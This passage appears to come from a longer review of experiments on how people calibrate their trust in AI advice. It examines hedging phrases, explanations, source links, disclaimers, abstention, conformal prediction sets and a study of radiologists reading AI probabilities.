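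On the multiple-choice questions, readers' calibration error came mainly from overestimating the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may have exaggerated this error for GPT-4o mini. The researchers wanted questions at every level of internal confidence, so they included more hard ones than usual. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger trivia sample but only 63% of the questions that participants saw, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have seemed overconfident. The selection cannot explain the gap for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full set and the selected questions. Overestimating a model's accuracy also doesn't explain a low AUC, which depends only on the order of a reader's ratings.

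### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, another 179 people saw answers that varied in length and stated confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, and its short ones had a median of 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. On the log-odds line described earlier, a longer explanation raises the intercept, or general trust, but does not steepen the slope.

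Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models write such convincing explanations for doubtful answers, though their experiments did not test either one. First, developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. Second, once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

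The wording strongly affected how likely readers thought an answer was to be right. They gave the lowest probabilities to answers that began "I am not sure", higher ones to "I am somewhat sure" and the highest to "I am sure". The experimenters had assigned these phrases regardless of the model's internal confidence, so readers could not use them to judge which answers were right.

The researchers estimated the effect of informative wording by keeping only the responses whose phrase matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" when internal confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" when it was between 65% and 75%, and "sure" when it was higher. In these responses, the discrimination gap was about two-thirds smaller for GPT-3.5, a third smaller for PaLM 2 and half as large for GPT-4o mini. The calibration gap also narrowed. For GPT-4o mini, readers ended up better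 calibrated than the model, whose internal confidence was somewhat too low.

The readers had received no training, so much of the original gap must have come from what the text left out, just as the word "flagged" left out how strong the insurance tool's flags were.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 instead of 0.69, still above the 0.59 for default explanations. The instructions to the models also changed the content of the explanations as well as their tone. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to explain why it was not sure, it sometimes produced arguments against its own answer, and in one example it ended up endorsing a different option. On the other hand, no participant saw phrases that were consistently informative, and people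 who did might learn to rely on them more.

Better judgements about the answers did not lead to better decisions. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording did not raise their accuracy, because a reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs another way to find the right one.

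### Hedges in newer models

GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini are several generations old, but more recent studies suggest that, by default, models still leave much of their uncertainty unstated. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones unprompted. A hedge therefore had a likelihood ratio of 2.2 in favour of the answer being wrong, or about 3.5 decibans. The absence of a hedge was much weaker evidence, with a ratio of 1.2 in favour of the answer being right. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for answers without one. Hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56.

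Models' confidence signals, such as agreement between repeated answers to the same question, are better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews studies of factual questions and finds AUCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, far from the perfect score of 1. In one example from the paper, a model that is wrong 25% of the time could reduce its error rate to 5% only by withholding more than half of its right answers. Wording matched to such signals would therefore hedge many right answers too.

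Asking a model to state its confidence as a number doesn't reliably produce a well-calibrated answer. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated, although two scored better than a human tester. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared several ways of extracting confidence on multiple-choice questions. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between repeated answers, then verbal phrases, and finally stated numbers.

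Readers also disagree about what the phrases mean, as they do with the verbal scales used in court. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages for the lowest and highest confidence that an AI's phrase could express. The range for a phrase averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers gave lower figures than others for phrases meant to express high confidence. However, a model wrote different phrases for each language, which may account for some of these differences.

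### Whether hedges lower reliance only on wrong answers

If a hedge makes people reject right answers as often as wrong ones, it reduces their trust without making them more sensitive to the strength of the evidence. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested whether hedges do this with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). Everyone could follow links or search the internet.

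| | Agreed with the AI's right answers | Agreed with the AI's wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw no AI answers | 78% | 35% |
| AI never hedged | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 93% | 56% |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89% | 48% |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 95% | 67% |
| General group, answers with a hedge | 83% | 52% |

Hedges reduced agreement with both right and wrong answers. First-person hedges lowered it by 4 percentage points for right answers and 8 for wrong ones, and general hedges lowered it by 12 and 15. Differences in percentage points are misleading near 100%, so d′, the measure of discrimination described earlier, gives a better comparison. Calculated from these agreement rates, d′ was about 1.3 in the first-person group with or without a hedge, and in the general group it fell from 1.2 to 0.9 with a hedge.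 By this measure, hedges did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

They could hardly have done so from the hedge alone, because the researchers had placed hedges at random. But a random hedge can still prompt people to check. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of answers with a hedge and 23% of answers without one. They also agreed with wrong answers without a hedge less often (56%) than people whose AI never hedged did (67%), so seeing some hedges may have made them more careful in general. Overall, 73% of their answers were right, compared with 64% in the group without hedges, a statistically significant difference. The separate analysis of right and wrong AI answers was exploratory. People who saw no AI answers got 74% right, about the same as the first-person group, because the AI was right only half the time.

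Hedges can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if they appear in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used recordings of a puzzle task in which a person tells an AI which piece to place but cannot see what it does. The 210 participants read the AI's messages and judged whether it had picked the right piece. With the original messages, they accepted 78% of wrong placements, and their judgments had an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing.

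Poelitz and colleagues then added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge when the placement was wrong. Participants now accepted 36% of wrong placements and 74% of right ones, a d′ of 1.0. But placing the hedges this way required knowing which placements were wrong, which an AI does not know. When the researchers instead placed the hedges using the model's own uncertainty, which flagged errors with an AUC of only about 0.55, participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. The researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

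In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty word by word in the AI's answers made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect errors. Marking uncertain relations between statements did not change how often people agreed, but it led them to check outside sources less.

### Explanations and links to sources

An explanation can reveal an error or make it more convincing. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional model. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to three sources.

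| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, as sensitivity requires. The sources were real and mostly accurate even when the answer was wrong, so anyone who opened them could find the contradiction. Citations outside the experiment may be worse. According to the literature summary in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), citations can increase trust even when they give an answer little support.

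Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source link. Overall, participants clicked on a link for about a quarter of the answers that included sources. They were right 60% of the time when they clicked, compared with 49% when they did not. Clicking may not explain the whole difference, because careful people may both click more and answer better.

Some readers also noticed contradictions. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers with consistent explanations. Because there were only three such questions, other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

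An explanation may add little once people have the underlying material. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, 2024) reports an earlier fact-checking experiment in which search results with a model's explanation were no more useful than search results alone.

### Evidence beside the verdict

People look at evidence much more often when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a verdict of true or false and a certainty percentage, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third read only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty. Participants then chose whether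 to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and reported what they had based their decision on.

| Basis for the decision | Share of decisions |
|---|---|
| Evidence documents | 68% |
| AI's explanation | 52% |
| AI's verdict | 41% |
| AI's certainty | 31% |
| Own knowledge | 20% |

Almost two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Among those without a real explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups, so some people apparently treated an explanation as a substitute for the evidence.

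Participants in the experiment by Warren and colleagues used 73% of the AI's right verdicts and 36% of its wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They told right answers from wrong ones much better than readers given default explanations in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but the tasks differed. Warren and colleagues also had no group without evidence, so their experiment cannot show how much the documents helped.

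Participants also responded to a certainty figure that was unrelated to accuracy. The researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty, yet people used 63% of high-certainty verdicts and 47% of low-certainty ones. The figure was also hard to interpret, because the researchers calculated it from entropy, a measure of how evenly the model divides its probability between the options. One verdict of "false" had a certainty of 31%. On one common scale of this kind, that corresponds to a probability of about 82%, but a reader who took 31% as the probability that the verdict was right would conclude that the claim was probably true.

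People also judged the evidence by its appearance. Some participants gave more credit to documents that contained statistics, even though they could not tell where the figures came from because the researchers had removed the names of the sources.

Participants who trusted the AI more based fewer decisions on the evidence (a correlation of −0.29) and more on the AI's explanations (0.26). Both correlations are modest, and differences in trust account for only about 8% of the variation in how much people used the evidence. The correlations also do not show that trust makes people stop checking, because participants rated their trust after the task. Those who read the documents closely may have trusted the AI less because they had found its mistakes. One participant, however, wrote that they checked the AI's claims because they did not trust it.

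Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation of 0.43 between trust and acceptance of the AI's verdicts across all participants, but a negative one within each of the three groups. Since the groups had similar levels of trust and acceptance, at least one of these results is probably a mistake.

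## Trials of aids meant to improve how people use AI advice

Links, hedges and explanations leave readers to decide how much to check. Designers have also tried stronger measures, such as making people answer before they see the advice, or hiding advice that may be wrong.

An aid of this kind should raise acceptance of right advice relative to wrong advice. Suppose people accept 70% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice. An aid that changes these figures to 60% and 40% has made people more cautious, and one that changes them to 80% and 62% has made them more trusting. Neither aid has helped them tell right advice from wrong, since d′, the measure of discrimination described earlier, stays at about 0.5. An aid that changed the figures to 75% and 40% would have helped, raising d′ to about 0.9.

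An aid that fails the test may still improve decisions. If each question has two possible answers and the AI is right in three-quarters of disagreements, people whom the aid has made more trusting settle about 70% of disagreements correctly, up from 65% without it. But if the AI gets worse and is right in only a quarter of disagreements, they settle 49% correctly, compared with 55% without the aid.

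### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, applied a test of this kind to three interventions. They had 400 people answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimate the number of beans in two jars from photographs. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers gave good and bad advice about equally often.

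The control group saw a recommended answer with a short explanation. The other groups saw the same advice with one change:

- **Disclaimer:** a sentence reminding people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** red or pink shading on words to which the model had given a low probability
- **Implicit answer:** an argument that never stated its conclusion, so people had to work out which option it supported or do the last step of the sum themselves

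The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own.

| | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and implicit answers significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio of right advice accepted to wrong advice accepted, which Bo and colleagues used to measure appropriate reliance. This ratio can slightly overstate improvement, because it can rise when people become more cautious without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. If the control group had kept the same d′, a measure of that ability, but accepted only 38% of wrong advice, it would have accepted about 48%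 of right advice, for a ratio of 1.27. About half of the apparent improvement from highlighting could therefore come from caution.

No intervention significantly improved the ratio on the bean estimates. If acceptance means moving more than halfway to the advice, implicit answers cut acceptance from 80% to 45% for helpful advice and from 61% to 45% for harmful advice.

The disclaimer's success is also uncertain. Its effect was the only significant one among 12 comparisons of the ratio, with a p-value of 0.04, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. They also warn that people who see the same disclaimer every day may learn to ignore it.

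On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they had made the right choice. When the groups were analysed separately, this difference was significant only for highlighting. A later review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), concludes from the trial that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour, and that adding friction can change how much people rely on advice without helping them tell good advice from bad.

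### Explanations of the AI's reasoning

An explanation should help if finding a flaw in it is easier than solving the problem alone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five earlier studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of AI advice that was hard to check. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 judged each price from the car's photographs and specifications, and was right about 75% of the cars. Explanations raised acceptance of its correct verdicts from 69.9% to 74.6%. Acceptance of its wrong verdicts went from 60.0% to 62.3%, which was not a statistically significant change. People made slightly more correct decisions with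 explanations, but the experiment gives no good evidence that they became better at spotting errors.

Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone. This raised acceptance of correct verdicts from 69.8% to 74.7% and of wrong ones from 58.1% to 64.2%, so people's ability to tell them apart (d′) stayed at about 0.3. People accepted the overall verdict more often when the two separate verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to accuracy. Greater trust did not make people less accurate here, since the group with both aids was right 66.9% of the time and would have been right 75% of the time by always following the AI.

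An explanation that argues only for the AI's answer may hide that answer's weaknesses. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation on problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school but were unlikely to be able to solve the problems themselves. The AI answered half of the problems correctly.

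| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures do not support so sharp a contrast. People who saw the full reasoning trace judged the same share of answers correctly (60.4% in both groups), and their d′ was about as high (0.57 against 0.54). However, only the arguments for and against clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers. With 25 people in each group, the gain in accuracy over people who saw no explanation (53.8%) could easily be due to chance.

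Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. Their participants answered ten LSAT questions with predictions from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. When participants also saw the model's explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct predictions, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the predictions. When the prediction was wrong, they found the correct answer 47.5% of the time with explanations and 27.5% without. With explanations, they answered 72.5% of all questions correctly, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

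The benefit did not carry over to visual puzzles in which people worked out a missing panel. There, people who saw the model's explanations recovered from only 16.2% of its errors, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups were not significant. In another experiment with such puzzles, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. The AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37% to 50%. The explanation barely changed their accuracy (49%) but made them more confident.

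The contrast fits the idea that explanations help people when they are easy to check. Anyone can compare a verbal argument with the text of an LSAT question, whereas checking a verbal description of a visual pattern may be as hard as solving the puzzle. But each condition in the LSAT experiment had only 20 people. Bo and colleagues' control group also saw explanations on LSAT questions, yet accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

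### Answering before seeing the advice

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can compare the two, and they have looked at the evidence before the AI can direct their attention. But they may also defend their answer against good advice.

In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) tested this with trainee teachers at a Chinese university. The trainees read 12 classroom scenarios and, for each, chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Half of the AI recommendations matched the answers of an expert panel, and the other half were misleading. For example, one scenario described a pupil who rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement.

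When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a correct final answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who answered before seeing it as for those who saw it first. When the recommendation was right, the odds were 0.82 times as high for those who answered first. This difference was not significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a 40% reduction in the odds to a 13% increase, so they do not rule out harm from answering first.

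Whether answering before seeing the advice improves overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that people who see the advice first are right 40% of the time when it is misleading and 80% of the time when it is good. Applying Yan's two odds ratios would change these figures to 56% and 77%. With equal amounts of good and bad advice, as in the experiment, answering first clearly improves overall accuracy. If the AI were right 90% of the time, answering first would lower overall accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points.

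Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) found, in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, that answering before seeing an AI's verdict did not protect doctors and final-year medical students from its errors. The 48 participants classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI they believed to be 96% accurate. Its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. When it was zero, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's verdict first.

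The researchers had predicted the opposite of this final difference, and with 24 people in each group, it may not replicate. But the participants who answered first clearly had better information than they used. Their unaided answers stayed about equally accurate throughout, while their confidence in those answers fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the stated accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants said afterwards, without prompting, that they had noticed the AI getting worse.

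Answering first is one of several "cognitive forcing" methods, which interrupt quick acceptance of advice. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions, such methods have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But it also reports that three of them failed in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Sets of plausible answers

An AI can give a set of possible answers instead of just one, with a larger set when it is less certain. The usual method is conformal prediction. Developers run the model on past cases with known answers and find a cut-off such that the model gave the right answer at least that probability in, say, 90% of the cases. For a new case, the system lists every answer whose probability reaches the cut-off.

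If the cut-off is 8% and a model gives pneumonia 70%, heart failure 20% and two other diagnoses 5% each, the doctor sees "pneumonia or heart failure". If new cases resemble the old ones, about 90% of sets chosen this way will contain the right diagnosis.

In a preregistered randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets that contained the right answer equally often. The size of a conformal set therefore seems to give people useful information about the model's uncertainty. The gain in accuracy does not show whether people can recognise when the right answer is missing from the set.

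Later work has questioned how well the guarantee serves the person making the decision. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that it is unclear how average coverage relates to people's goals and strategies, and compare the sets with calibrated probabilities. The 90% is an average over many cases, so the sets could include the correct diagnosis for 98% of easy patients and 70% of hard ones. A set also doesn't show how strongly the model favours one diagnosis over another. In the example, the model favoured pneumonia by 3.5 to 1, but the doctor would see the same two diagnoses if the model had given them nearly equal probabilities of 46% and 44%.

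### An AI that abstains

An AI that withholds doubtful advice removes some errors before anyone can accept them. Developers often estimate the benefit by assuming that, when advice is withheld, people decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have more than one.

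For one group, the system hid all of its wrong predictions, along with a few right ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the predictions that the system hid or would have hidden.

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions visible | 50% | 41% | 55% |
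| AI abstained | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Abstention stopped the AI from causing unneeded treatment, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. This happened even though they had confirmed beforehand that a hidden prediction could be either positive or negative. They may have taken a missing score for one disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, or concentrated on the diseases for which the AI did give a score. The experiment also tested abstention under better conditions than it would have in practice, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide.

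Abstention may also change how people treat the advice they do receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people a series of personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group had an AI that always gave advice. The other group learned that their AI would advise only when it judged its advice useful, and it withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. Both groups then received advice on two final decisions.

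Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, abstention raised acceptance of this final advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, acceptance fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, but the change was not significant. Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tires people who trust their own judgement. Those with high self-ratings did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but the researchers estimated that this raised acceptance by only about 2 percentage points.

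All of the advice in this experiment was correct, and the AI abstained at random, so the results cannot show whether abstention helps people reject wrong advice. The self-rated experts gave more correct final answers than the other participants. If some of the advice had been wrong, the same increase in acceptance might have made their answers less accurate.

### Letting the person and the AI answer separately

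All the aids described so far leave one person to judge the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues argue for avoiding that judgement. In the procedure introduced earlier, the person and the AI answer independently, and a second person who has not seen the AI's answer settles any disagreement.

The researchers tested the procedure on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgements about skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and criminal rearrest. They paired people's recorded unaided answers and calculated what the procedure would have produced. The procedure beat ordinary advice-taking in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by about 4.5 points overall. People of low ability gained the most, at 8 points, while those of high ability gained 1.9 points.

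The person and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. The table shows what happened next.

| | Person who sees the AI's advice | Second person who does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the AI when it is right | 34% | 71% |
| Sides with the AI when it is wrong | 20% | 53% |

By the test used in this section, the second person is hardly better than the person who takes advice, with a d′ of 0.48 compared with 0.43. The procedure gets more cases right because it follows the AI far more often, and the AI was right in most disagreements. In every 100 cases, the AI was right in about 21 disagreements and the person in about 13. Advice-takers ended up right in about 17 of these 34, and the second person in about 21. On these averages, someone who followed the AI in every disagreement would also have been right in about 21.

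The procedure therefore fails when the second person is poor at the task. On the hotel reviews, where people did little better than chance, it did worse than some forms of advice with explanations. Across the five datasets that allowed the comparison, it also did slightly worse than ordinary advice when the second person was among the least accurate third. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was right about 12 percentage points less often than people who received advice, so it suits settings where the AI's errors are rare and not unusually serious. It also cannot catch an error that the first person and the AI share.

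Nobody in these datasets knew they were settling a disagreement. In practice, a senior doctor who receives only disputed cases will know that each one is difficult and may behave differently.

A rule like this takes the final decision away from the person who first handled the case. A doctor could examine a patient, reach a diagnosis and then have to accept a different one from an AI and a colleague, while the patient still holds that doctor responsible. Berger and colleagues reply that the rule protects human judgement, because people form their views without the AI's influence and keep practising their skills, and a human approves every final choice. They argue that under the usual arrangement people still make the final decision but may lose the ability to make it well.

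This addresses the worry about judgement better than the worry about responsibility. At least one person has reached each final answer independently, but nobody has to compare the reasons on each side. A hospital would still have to decide who is responsible for a diagnosis that the first doctor rejected. Schlicker and colleagues found that doctors given ordinary AI advice rarely noticed that the AI was failing, and suggest that hospitals and developers may therefore need to share accountability with them.

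### What each aid asks of people

| Aid | Work for the person | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Reading one sentence | The person |
| Explanation | Following and checking an argument | The person |
| Answering first | A full answer to every case | The person |
| Answer set | Choosing within the set, and understanding what its guarantee covers | The person |
| Abstention | A full answer whenever the AI is silent | The person |
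| Separate answers | A full answer to every case, and a second person for 22% to 49% of cases | The second person, in disagreements |

Making people work harder on AI advice does not reliably improve their decisions. In Bo and colleagues' trial, the disclaimer added little time and had the best result. Implicit answers nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice for the bean estimates but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

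Answer sets require the most numeracy, because a doctor who reads "90%" as the chance for this particular patient will trust some sets too much. People don't need to understand probability to use separate answers, because nobody has to decide how much weight to give the AI.

None of these aids requires people to find out whether they were right, unlike the experiment in which participants learned to correct misleading confidence scores. But developers still need data on outcomes to set the cut-off for an answer set or decide when an AI should abstain, and an organisation needs them to know whether its second opinions are good enough to settle disagreements. Having people answer before they see the AI's advice also leaves a record of their initial answers, an advantage the experiments did not measure. An organisation can later compare this record with the outcomes to learn when its staff should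 have kept their own answer.

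## An experiment with radiologists who see an AI's probabilities

Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays and showed them an AI's probabilities for some of the cases. Reading chest X-rays is part of radiologists' ordinary work, whereas most participants in the trials of decision aids were judging unfamiliar material. The team also tried to measure how much the AI's output added to what each radiologist had already seen. They first released the study in 2023, and the figures below come from the August 2026 version.

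### Four versions of the same task

The X-rays came from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Radiologists always saw the image. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. The history can matter a great deal because a cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough suggests pneumonia, while the absence of one makes cancer more likely.

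For each possible finding, the radiologist set a probability on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart or the centre of the chest.

The team needed radiologists' judgements of the same cases with and without the AI. A radiologist who sees a case twice may remember it, so the team used three designs.

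| Design | Radiologists | Patients each | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each condition, and no patient twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings |
| 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI, then with it |

Radiologists seem to have forgotten the AI's probabilities during the two-week gap, since their estimates moved towards the AI's probability when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session. The third design doesn't depend on forgetting, but it can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look. The average results were similar in all three designs.

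The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York. They relied on specialists because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors usually order further tests only for patients they already suspect of being ill. The specialists read every case with its clinical history, and the researchers counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%.

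### An accurate AI that did not help on average

The AI ranked cases with an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's probability and the radiologist's reached 0.88, so each probability contained information the other lacked.

However, the AI's lead depends on the standard. When the researchers used the consensus of the other participants instead of the specialists, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of radiologists.

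The experiment measured error as the gap between a radiologist's stated probability and the standard, with a present finding counted as 100% and an absent one as 0%. Without clinical history or the AI's output, the error averaged 22.6 percentage points. Clinical history reduced it by about 0.9 points, or 4%. The AI's output increased it by 0.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they had not ignored the AI.

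The average combines opposite effects. Seeing the AI's probability for a finding made radiologists more accurate when it was below 20%, but less accurate when it was in the middle of the scale, where it also led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but led those who had been confident that a finding was absent to do worse.

The error measure could explain some of this harm, but not all of it. Suppose a radiologist correctly raises her estimate from 5% to 10%. Nine in ten such patients don't have the condition, so her expected error rises from 14 points to 18 even though her judgement has improved. But Agarwal and colleagues calculated that someone who combined the information correctly would have had a lower error on this measure with the AI than without it.

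The effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-analysed the data for 15 findings and found that yes-or-no agreement with the specialists was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. These percentages are high only because most findings were rare, and someone who called every finding absent would have scored higher.

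Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI, as did those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy. The second pattern matches the face-judging experiment described earlier, in which people who misjudged their own ability benefited less. The pattern among radiologists is fairly fragile, though, and fell just short of statistical significance when Martin gave every radiologist equal weight.

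### Under-weighting and double counting

Agarwal and colleagues explain their results with the log-odds formula described earlier. In the version that fits best, radiologists made two errors. They gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, when both should be 1. They also treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

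An example shows why only the second error makes the AI's help harmful. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance that the patient has it, and the AI also gives 30%. She recommends follow-up if the chance is above one in three. This is close to the typical threshold in the experiment, where radiologists treated a missed finding as about twice as bad as a false alarm.

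By itself, the AI's 30% has a likelihood ratio of 2.4. If she gives it a weight of 0.26 and her own reading full weight, she treats the ratio as 1.26, reaches a probability of 35% and recommends follow-up.

| What the AI's 30% is based on | Correct probability | Her probability | Her change of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate sign that she missed | 51% | 35% | Right |
| The shadow she has already seen | 30% | 35% | Wrong |

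In the first row, she under-weights new evidence, so she stops partway between her first estimate and the correct one. If that partial move takes her past the threshold, the full move would have too. Under-weighting can therefore keep her from benefiting from good advice, but it can't turn a good decision into a bad one. In the second row, there is no new evidence, so any change to her estimate is a mistake.

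Double counting can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. If the AI usually gives about 60% when a shadow like this one is a real sign of disease, its 30% is mildly reassuring, and her own estimate should be below 30%. But if she compares the AI's figure only with the 15% base rate, her estimate will be above 30%.

Under-weighting is guaranteed to do no harm only if the radiologist gives her own evidence full weight. The estimated weight is 0.88, slightly less than full, so a radiologist close to the threshold could still cross it wrongly without double counting.

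### How well the explanation fits

Agarwal and colleagues compared versions of the model with and without double counting. The version with both errors fit the data best and was the only one that reproduced the harm from uncertain AI outputs.

They also sorted cases by how the AI should affect a radiologist who double counts. In 25% of assessments, it should help. In 22.5%, it should do harm, because its output seems to favour one conclusion but, given the radiologist's own reading, favours the other. In the rest, it could do either. The table shows changes in error in percentage points, and negative numbers are improvements.

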